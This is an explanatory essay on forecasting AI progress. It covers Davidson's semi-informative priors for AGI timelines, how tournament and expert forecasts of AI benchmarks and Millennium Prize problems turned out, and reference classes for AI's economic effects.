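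He chose the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as before. He took the typical rate to be 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. He used 11 percent for AI, based on growth in published papers over the previous 20 years.

At that rate, each year of AI research brings about as many trials as 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure count as about 159, and the next 16 years count as about 40. With f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 is

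40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8 percent

This estimate is nearly double the one from calendar years. But faster growth can't raise it indefinitely, because growth adds past failures as well as future trials. If growth is the same before and after 2020, the estimate stays below 16/80, or 20 percent.

Computing power had been growing much faster than the number of researchers. In Davidson's third version, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. He assumed that the price of computing power would fall 100-fold by 2036, and that spending on the largest system would rise from about \$4.6 million in 2020 to between \$100 million and \$100 billion. The computing power used for the largest system would then grow by a factor of about 2,000 to 2 million.

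Davidson also had to estimate how much research a given increase in computing power was worth. He relied on an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score 44-fold in seven years. A 44-fold gain is about five and a half doublings, and the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treated five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research. This gave a probability of 7 percent by 2036 with low spending and 13 percent with high spending.

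Davidson also tried basing f on how much computation a brain performs by the age of 30, or on how much all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. The evolutionary version started counting trials only when developers used enough computing power to run a human brain for two weeks, which removed most of the past failures. Including these versions raised his central estimate based on computing power to 15 percent. He admitted that the biological comparisons departed somewhat from the spirit of his report, which was meant to avoid claims about how AGI would work.

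Davidson combined the three versions in a weighted average. For his central estimate, he gave 30 percent of the weight each to calendar years, research effort and computing power, and the other 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can never be built. After adjusting those weights for the failure to build AGI up to 2020, he got an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100.

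His low estimate for 2036 was 1 percent, with f = 1/1000, no weight on computing power and a 20 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible. His high estimate was 18 percent, with f = 1/100, rapid growth in research and computing, and most of the weight on counting from 2000. The reference classes alone gave about 4 percent, so roughly half of his central estimate came from how fast he expected the inputs to grow.

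### Letting the failures reweight the classes

Suppose one forecaster uses the optimistic estimate for ambitious technologies, 1/50, and another uses the conservative one, 1/300. Someone who trusted both equally in 1956 should no longer do so in 2020, because the failures were more likely under one estimate than under the other. The chance of 64 failures in a row is

(1/f − 1)/(1/f − 1 + 64)

which is 49/113, or 43 percent, for f = 1/50 and 299/363, or 82 percent, for f = 1/300. To update the weights, one multiplies each starting weight by the chance of what happened and rescales the results to add up to 1. The weight on 1/50 becomes 0.43/(0.43 + 0.82), or about 35 percent, and the weight on 1/300 becomes about 65 percent. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is

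0.35 × 12.4 + 0.65 × 4.2 ≈ 7 percent

Keeping the weights equal would have given 8.3 percent. The difference is small because most of the adjustment for the failures happens within each estimate. Before any failures, an f of 1/50 gives a 25 percent chance of success in 16 years, and the 64 failures reduce this to 12.4 percent.

Davidson uses the example of a button to show why the weights need to change. One theory is that each press has a 50 percent chance of making a sound, and the other is that the button never makes one. Someone who gives both theories equal weight must think the chance of three silent presses is at least 50 percent, since the second theory guarantees silence. But if they keep the weights equal after each silent press, they will give every press a 25 percent chance of a sound, and three silent presses a chance of 0.75³, or about 42 percent, which contradicts the 50 percent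 minimum.

When a forecaster allows for the possibility that AGI can't be built at all, reweighting can make a higher f lead to a lower chance of AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives impossibility a 20 percent chance in 1956 and uses a single value of f for the rest. With f = 1/100, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 29 percent by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent. With f = 1/10, the chance that it is impossible rises to 67 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 5.9 percent. This happens because 64 years of failure are stronger evidence of impossibility if AGI was expected to be easy. Davidson took this as another reason to avoid a very high f.

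Trials without the event can do little to settle disputes between low estimates. If a forecaster starts with equal weight on probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 per trial, the weights after 64 such trials are 49 and 51 percent. The two forecasts still differ by a factor of more than nine.

Even for 1/50 and 1/300, the ratio of the two weights can never exceed 299/49, or about 6 to 1, however many failures occur. By the time the ratio nears that limit, the disagreement hardly matters. After 1,000 failures, the two estimates of the next year's chance would be 1/1,050 and 1/1,300.

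### Objections to the model

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's summary, called the model's conclusions "worthless" because the chance of success is constant in every trial. The commenter argued that the first attempts at an invention have essentially no chance, and that the chance stays low until the prerequisites are in place, after which success becomes nearly inevitable.

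Another reader replied with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for a light bulb. He could have succeeded on his first try if he had happened to start with carbonized cotton. The critic answered that ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light, and that someone had patented an incandescent bulb about 40 years before Edison's. Edison's tests came at the end of a much longer effort, and a constant chance of success was plausible only for that last part.

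The critic seems right about the history of inventions, and Davidson agreed that a constant chance is unrealistic, but he argued that it makes little difference to the forecast for 2036. He tried a model in which AGI requires several independent parts, keeping the chance of success within the first 100 years the same. With two parts, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and with 100 parts it rose to 6.9 percent. Early success is less likely when researchers need several parts, so more of the probability falls in later decades. He also argued that other reasonable models would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, though he conceded that this argument wasn't conclusive.

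This defense works only if the forecaster doesn't know how many parts are left. Suppose researchers had worked on three independent parts since 1956 and finished none. Laplace's rule would give each part a 20 percent chance of being finished by 2036, and all three a 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, chance. If only one easy part remained, the chance could be far higher than any of Davidson's estimates. He deliberately left out evidence about the remaining parts, and people who think they have it should give his forecast less weight.

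The same critic doubted that a "first trial" of AGI had a definite meaning. This is a serious problem for Laplace's rule but a smaller one for Davidson, since moving the start date has the same effect as changing f. For example, a forecaster who starts in 5000 BC with f = 1/100 and counts 139 failures before 1956 makes the same forecasts as one who starts in 1956 with f = 1/239. Forecasters can therefore treat a dispute about when AI research began as a dispute about how hard AGI looked in 1956.

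A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a subtler objection under *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*. Davidson gave AGI a low f because it belongs with highly ambitious technologies, but the commenter suspected that we call it highly ambitious only because researchers have failed to build it for 65 years. If so, Davidson counted those failures twice, once in choosing f and again in updating it. The commenter, who still preferred Laplace's rule, added that the Dartmouth participants had been "gloriously optimistic".

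Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all work. Even in his list of quick and dramatic technical advances, the average time to success was over 50 years. But he accepted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range for f, in which case the range was too low. If someone without that knowledge would have chosen 1/100 instead of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 8.9 percent instead of 4.2 percent.

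The choice of classes is also open to dispute. Davidson picked these four because he could get a usable number from each, not because he thought they were the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time between the first idea for a technology and its realization. For flight, that time would run from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would give, but ancient ambitions would probably give a much lower probability than his list of successful research projects.

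The method might also seem to give a non-negligible probability to anything that has never happened, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson would give such events a lower f because no serious field is working on them, an earlier start date because people tried for centuries, and a higher initial chance of being impossible. These adjustments are sensible, but each is a judgment about the particular case, and the formula shows only how that judgment affects the forecast, not whether it is right.

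### What has overtaken the 2021 figures

At the end of 2020, Davidson forecast an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He calculated that this would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. In the simplest version, with yearly trials and f = 1/300, the chance falls from 4.2 to 2.9 percent. Nearly all of that drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16. The five extra failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1/364 to 1/369.

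The larger problem is that these updates ignore what AI learned to do in the meantime. Only AGI counts as a success, so with yearly trials, a year of rapid progress lowers the forecast as much as a year without progress. Davidson warned in 2021 that leaving out AI's abilities probably made his near-term forecasts too high, because AI was still far from matching people at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. AI has since begun to do original research in mathematics, and the same omission now probably makes the forecasts too low.

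## Past rate or recent trend: how forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasters who, unlike Davidson, take AI's recent progress into account have to decide how much more to expect. They can assume things will stay as they are, extend a trend, or expect it to speed up.

Suppose AI systems can handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Over the past decade this length has doubled every eight months, but in the past year it has doubled every four. A forecaster could get any of these answers:

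| Assumption | Task length in 6 months | In 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Long-run trend | 1.7 hours | 8 hours |
| Recent trend | 2.8 hours | 64 hours |
| Acceleration | 2.9 hours | about 420 hours |

In the last row, the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The formula gives an infinite length after 40 months, so the projection can't be extended that far.

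Choosing a row means choosing a reference class. A forecaster who uses the long-run trend expects the next two years to resemble the whole decade, while one who uses the recent trend expects them to resemble only the past year. The last two rows differ by a factor of more than six after two years, but the first six months of results would barely help a forecaster choose between them.

### First results from a 2022 tournament

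In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Thirty-eight of these resolved by mid-2025, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the average probabilities that each group gave to four AI results that occurred:

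| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same advances in language models, so they should count as closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

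Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in green technology, after underestimating it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Someone who concluded from AI that people underestimate new technology, and so predicted faster progress everywhere, would have made these forecasts worse.

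Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

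Predicting no change was a good rule for the typical question in the tournament, but it would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. The rule's overall record is therefore useful only to a forecaster who can tell which kind of question they have, and that judgment is itself a choice of reference class.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, that would lift a median forecaster to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. Taking the median could do little for the AI forecasts because most people erred in the same direction.

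### One solution in 25 years

A later survey covered harder mathematics, the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven unsolved problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts from industry, universities and policy organizations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In August and September 2025 it asked them for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems.

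In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers from 277 experts were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed a lot with one another. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50 percent and another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that only one problem had been solved in 25 years, a rate of 4 percent a year. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution within n years would be 1 − 0.96ⁿ, or 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by the end of 2030 and 46 percent by the end of 2040.

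The first two figures are almost the same as the expert medians. The experts may not have calculated their forecasts this way, and the calculation covers solutions by anyone, with or without AI. But the median expert's forecast for 2030 was no higher than someone could have reached by assuming that mathematics would progress at its past rate and that AI would help with the next solutions.

One solution in 25 years is also too little data to estimate the yearly rate precisely. If solutions arrive at random at a steady rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 22 percent a year. The past rate was therefore weaker evidence against a high forecast than it may have seemed.

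The high forecasters mostly ignored this rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. They pointed to AI's gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and its progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. They also cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the prize problems with a team of mathematicians, perhaps within a year or a year and a half.

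The low forecasters thought the benchmarks were a poor comparison. One mathematician noted that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while a Millennium problem can take up an entire career and remain unsolved. AI systems also solved under 10 percent of FrontierMath's hardest tier at the time. Some forecasters doubted that language models could invent new concepts, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

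The forecasters who used the past rate and those who used the recent trend were measuring different things. Solutions to Millennium problems had no trend to extend. The trend was in test scores, and a forecaster who used it had to decide whether difficult questions with known answers were similar enough to questions that nobody had answered.

### How one superforecaster reached 2, 40 and 80 percent

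Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the LEAP research, was much more confident than the median expert about 2030. He explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Mayland started from the resolution rules and gave only a 2 percent chance that a problem would count as solved by the end of 2027. The Clay institute would have to accept the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Someone would therefore have had to publish the solution by the end of 2025. The expert median of 10 percent suggests that many people either missed the two-year rule or expected the panel to apply it loosely.

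He then considered the past rate and rejected "one in 25 years" as too high because the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, and he put the problems' average age at roughly 100 years. One solution to seven problems over 100 years is one per 700 problem-years. With six problems left, the rate is about 0.9 percent a year, or 4 percent by the end of 2030.

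This correction seems wrong. The Clay institute chose problems that were still open in 2000, so a problem solved in 1950 could not have made the list. The years before 2000 therefore contain only failures, and including them makes the rate too low. Davidson's list of research projects had the opposite fault, since it left out the failures.

Mayland gave the past rate little weight. He said he didn't know whether benchmarks were a useful reference class. He thought FrontierMath's hardest problems were somewhat closer to the prize problems than the Olympiad was, but he was wary of drawing conclusions from either. He also noted that things people find very hard can be easy for AI, so his own sense of the problems' difficulty might mislead him.

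Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast the most. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was a serious person or was exaggerating, and he evidently leaned toward serious. He also thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040.

Finally, he did a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why. He might have believed too much hype or underestimated AI. He thought the second was more likely, because DeepMind was already using its AI on the problem and the AI wasn't going to get worse. He settled on 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

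Mayland's 40 percent was bolder than it looks, because the two-year wait requires a solution to be published by the end of 2028. If Mayland thought a solution published by then had a two-thirds chance of being accepted in time, 40 percent implies a 60 percent chance of publication by that date. At the past rate of 4 percent a year, that chance would be only about 13 percent.

### What happened in 2026

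On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who did not contribute as subject experts. The year and a half that Hassabis had estimated ended in July, so his estimate was about two months too early, and the result came from a different company.

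Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within a day, independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed that every step was valid, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day.

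Hardly anyone had forecast that AI would help prove the Riemann hypothesis as early as 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The Metaculus forecast for a proof was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and near 2035 just before the announcement. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so forecasters there probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the site showed, but still well after 2026.

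The LEAP question nevertheless remains open. The Clay institute has said that checking by computer doesn't meet its rules and that mathematicians must also understand a proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Because of the two-year wait, neither solution can count before late 2028. The award for the Poincaré conjecture came in 2010, more than seven years after the proof appeared in 2002, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A similar delay would push acceptance into 2033 or 2034, and the 2030 question would resolve "no" even though AI would have solved two problems in 2026.

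This makes the Brier score a poor guide to who understood AI progress. When the 2027 question resolves "no", as it almost certainly will, Mayland's 2 percent will score 0.0004 and the expert median of 10 percent will score 0.01. If the question had asked only whether AI would solve a problem by then, the same forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81, though Mayland would presumably have given that question a much higher number. A forecaster who gave 2 percent because they thought AI couldn't do the mathematics will get the same excellent score as Mayland.

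### Counting solved problems

A count over a fixed list of problems is better evidence than two famous proofs, which could be flukes or examples picked to support a view. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, used lists that mathematicians had drawn up earlier, including the Millennium problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems. It concluded that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up, but that the change was hard to measure.

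In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The old average was therefore less than one a year, and the new rate is equivalent to 64 a year, at least 68 times as high. Forecasters could not have predicted this rate by extending the trend in solved problems.

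djbinder found no sign that AI was only good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving that something always holds. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The wave also gives forecasters a new reference class, open problems given to a strong AI model. In October OpenAI reported full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 such problems, or 9 percent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of the problems posed. They add that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 percent. The rate evidently depends a great deal on who picks the problems and what counts as a solution, and it will go out of date with each new model.

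### Forecasts set halfway between two trends

Mathematics was an extreme case, but forecasters also underestimated progress on more ordinary measures. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and that experts had done somewhat better.

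| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming contests) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

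Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on the LEAP panel expected a FrontierMath score of 75 percent by 2030. Todd's task-length forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 did better, and seemed on track in October. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries.

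Todd predicted slower AI progress than occurred, which he blames mainly on how he chose between two trends. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster pace.

A single number was the wrong format for the forecast, though halfway between the two trends was a reasonable place to put one. In the example at the start of this section, the task length doubles three times in two years on the long-run trend and six times on the recent one. Halfway between them is four and a half doublings, or about 23 hours. That forecast is almost three times too low if the recent trend continues and almost three times too high if the long-run trend returns. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely would do better to say so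 and give a separate forecast for each.

Forecasters should also update the odds as results come in. Suppose a measure rises by one point a quarter on the old trend and two points on the new one, with random variation of one point in each quarter. If the new trend is correct, four quarters of data will typically turn even odds into about 7 to 1, or 88 percent, in its favor. After eight quarters, the odds will be about 55 to 1. So being undecided made sense in early 2025, but much less sense by the end of that year. Todd says he had corrected his forecasts by then and that they were more accurate afterwards.

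Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to one from 10 to 12 percent, when it was equivalent to one from 10 to 20. A forecast depends on the scale used to extend the trend. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2 to 4 percent in a year. Adding two points a year gives 12 percent four years later. Doubling it every year gives 64 percent. Multiplying the odds by the same factor each year, which keeps the score from passing 100 percent, gives 42 percent. All three extend the same two data points, so two people can agree to use the recent trend and still give very different forecasts.

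### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI that takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a July update raised the figure to about 75 percent.

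Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5 percent. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated progress, expecting 88 percent by the end of the year when the result was 81. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year, far below Todd's estimate of around $65 billion for Anthropic's revenue.

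The grade also depends on how one groups the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories such as benchmarks and computing power, which gives a pace of 58 to 66 percent. Averaging all the predictions together gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures, which is to their credit, since they wrote the scenario.

Even at 65 percent, *AI 2027* was closer to events than most forecasts in Todd's comparison. Todd reports that AI company leaders were also a little too optimistic, and that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This correction is based on past errors, whereas Kokotajlo imagined someone adding ten years on intuition. But Todd worked it out after the fact, from one 18-month period.

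### Did trends win on merit?

Since 2022, the recent trend has clearly been a better guide to AI progress than the past rate. One explanation is that recent trends are generally the better reference class. Another is that AI progress happened to speed up, so any forecaster who tended to predict fast progress would have done well.

The XPT is the best evidence for the first explanation. Extending the current trend beat individual forecasters on a set of questions that included nuclear weapons and renewable energy as well as AI. But on slow-moving questions, extending the trend gives nearly the same answer as assuming no change, and both rules did well, so the result supports simple rules in general more than extending trends.

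The AI results fit the second explanation at least as well. A forecaster in early 2025 who extended the trend from before 2024 would also have been following a trend, but would have fallen even further behind the actual results than Todd did. Following the recent trend worked only for people who measured it from the right date, and the case for that date was much weaker then than it is now. Benchmarks, revenue and solved problems also depend on the same models from a few companies, so dozens of correct forecasts about them amount to something like one test. In the semiconductor industry, the same confidence in trends led to targets for processor speed that were far too high after 2004.

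Forecasters who built acceleration into their models have not predicted its timing well either. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the speedup due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November. METR's estimate is uncertain (it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace), but if it is roughly right, the speedup came earlier than even forecasters who had expected acceleration for years thought likely.

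A fairer test would use a rule fixed in advance, such as always extending the trend of the last two years on a stated scale, and apply it to many technologies, including some that stalled. The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will help a little. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists.

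Forecasters may now be making the opposite mistake. In the week or so after the Riemann proof, the market price for P versus NP, another Millennium problem, being resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought the price should already have been above 5 percent.

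## Ordinary technology or a new growth era: classes for AI's economic effects

Forecasters mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do by late 2026, but their economic forecasts have been more accurate. Todd wrote in October that he and most others had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then, and there hadn't been any. Forecasters disagree far more about the coming decades, partly because they compare AI with different things.

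One reference class contains technologies such as electricity, cars and computers, which took decades to spread while economic growth stayed near its trend. The other contains farming and industry, after which the world economy grew many times faster.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, whose forecasts mostly fit the class of ordinary technologies. Robin Hanson and Tom Davidson have each used the class of new growth eras to argue that much faster growth is possible.

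| Forecast | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| US, typical official or private long-run forecast | 1.7% | 41 years |
| US, median economist | 2.5% | 28 years |
| US in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, median economist | 3.5% | 20 years |
| World, Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| World, Hanson's next growth era | | 1 week to 1 month |

An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

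### Technologies that took decades to spread

The best-known case for classing AI as an ordinary technology is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They expect AI's effects to be large but slow, unfolding "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, people start using the products, and organizations and laws adapt. He compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and work around them, which took decades.

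In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against measuring adoption by how many people have access to AI. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. But a barrier to adoption can also fall quickly. Use of these models rose sharply after OpenAI made ChatGPT pick the model automatically.

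They also say that a new AI breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. This seems fair, since the proofs that AI produced in 2026 don't show how fast hospitals or law firms will reorganize.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't make AI an ordinary technology. Hanson's history supports this. By his account, farming took a few millennia to displace hunting and industry took a few centuries to displace farming, so AI could start slowly and still belong in the same class as farming and industry.

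Electricity and computers mattered even though growth stayed near its trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the economists' survey, notes that productivity growth rose by 0.6 percentage points during the computer boom of the late 1990s. American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, and that trend already includes the benefits of electricity, cars and computers. Without new technologies of that size, growth would probably have slowed. Someone who puts AI in this class can therefore expect it to transform many jobs and still forecast 2 percent growth.

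### Two transitions and 54 data points

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes world output since two million BC as a series of eras, each with its own steady growth rate. He tried both a sum of four exponential curves and a combination of three that allows transitions to be sudden or gradual. In the second version, which he prefers, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 under farming and eventually every 6.3 under industry. The industrial figure is shorter than today's doubling time of 15 years because the industrial transition is still unfinished in this version.

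The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, but their forecasts are very different. If growth speeds up by as much as it did in one of the earlier transitions, the next doubling time is between about 2.6 weeks and four years in the first version, and between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks in the second.

Hanson's forecast of a week to a month, which he repeated in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, fits the second version better. Dividing that version's 6.3 years by past speedups of 60- to 250-fold gives roughly the range he forecast, while dividing 15 years by the same speedups gives longer times.

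The early data are also thin. Hanson had 54 data points, most of them from the last 12,000 years. He used two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, one from genetic evidence. Nobody measured output for most of history, so the economist Brad De Long inferred it from population, assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person.

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth to 2000. The first predicted a 35-fold increase and the one he prefers predicted 22-fold, while the actual increase was 37-fold. The first version came close, but the industrial era had already begun by 1900, so this doesn't test whether anyone can forecast the start of a new era. His preferred version did badly at forecasting that. If the industrial era had lasted as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next era would have started in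 1976 or 1996.

With only two past transitions, the forecast also depends on what we count as an opportunity for another. Hanson counts nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. If we treat these 26 doublings as trials, two of which produced a transition, Laplace's rule gives a 28 percent chance of another within the next three doublings, or 45 years if each takes 15. If we instead treat each of two million years as a trial, the rule gives about 0.007 percent over the same 45 years. Doublings seem the better unit, since a larger economy has more people who might find a new way to grow, but two transitions are too few to establish that.

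History may not consist of separate eras at all. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves open whether growth moved between eras or accelerated continuously. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, modeled continuous acceleration as

growth rate = s × (output)^B

where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and output eventually becomes infinite. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman put B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, so growth becomes about 46 percent faster each time output doubles. But when he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave a probability of about 0.1 to output as high as that of 1820. He accepted that acceleration may come in episodes, and thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might not add much to a verbal argument.

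### Whether AI can restart an old feedback loop

World economic growth has also stopped accelerating, at least for now. It first passed 0.03 percent a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in about 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the time needed for a tenfold rise had kept shrinking by the same factor, growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s.

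Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation for this. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. After about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose, which broke the loop. AI could restore the loop if it could do research and other work as well as people, because more output would then pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

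This is the best reason to treat AI as different in kind from electricity or earlier computers. A microscope or a spreadsheet makes a researcher more productive, but a capable enough AI would let a company use its profits to manufacture more researchers. The explanation also makes the argument less dependent on the number of past transitions, because people can examine the cause it proposes.

Davidson's argument still needs AI that replaces nearly all human work, not just some of it. A standard growth model shows why:

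output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

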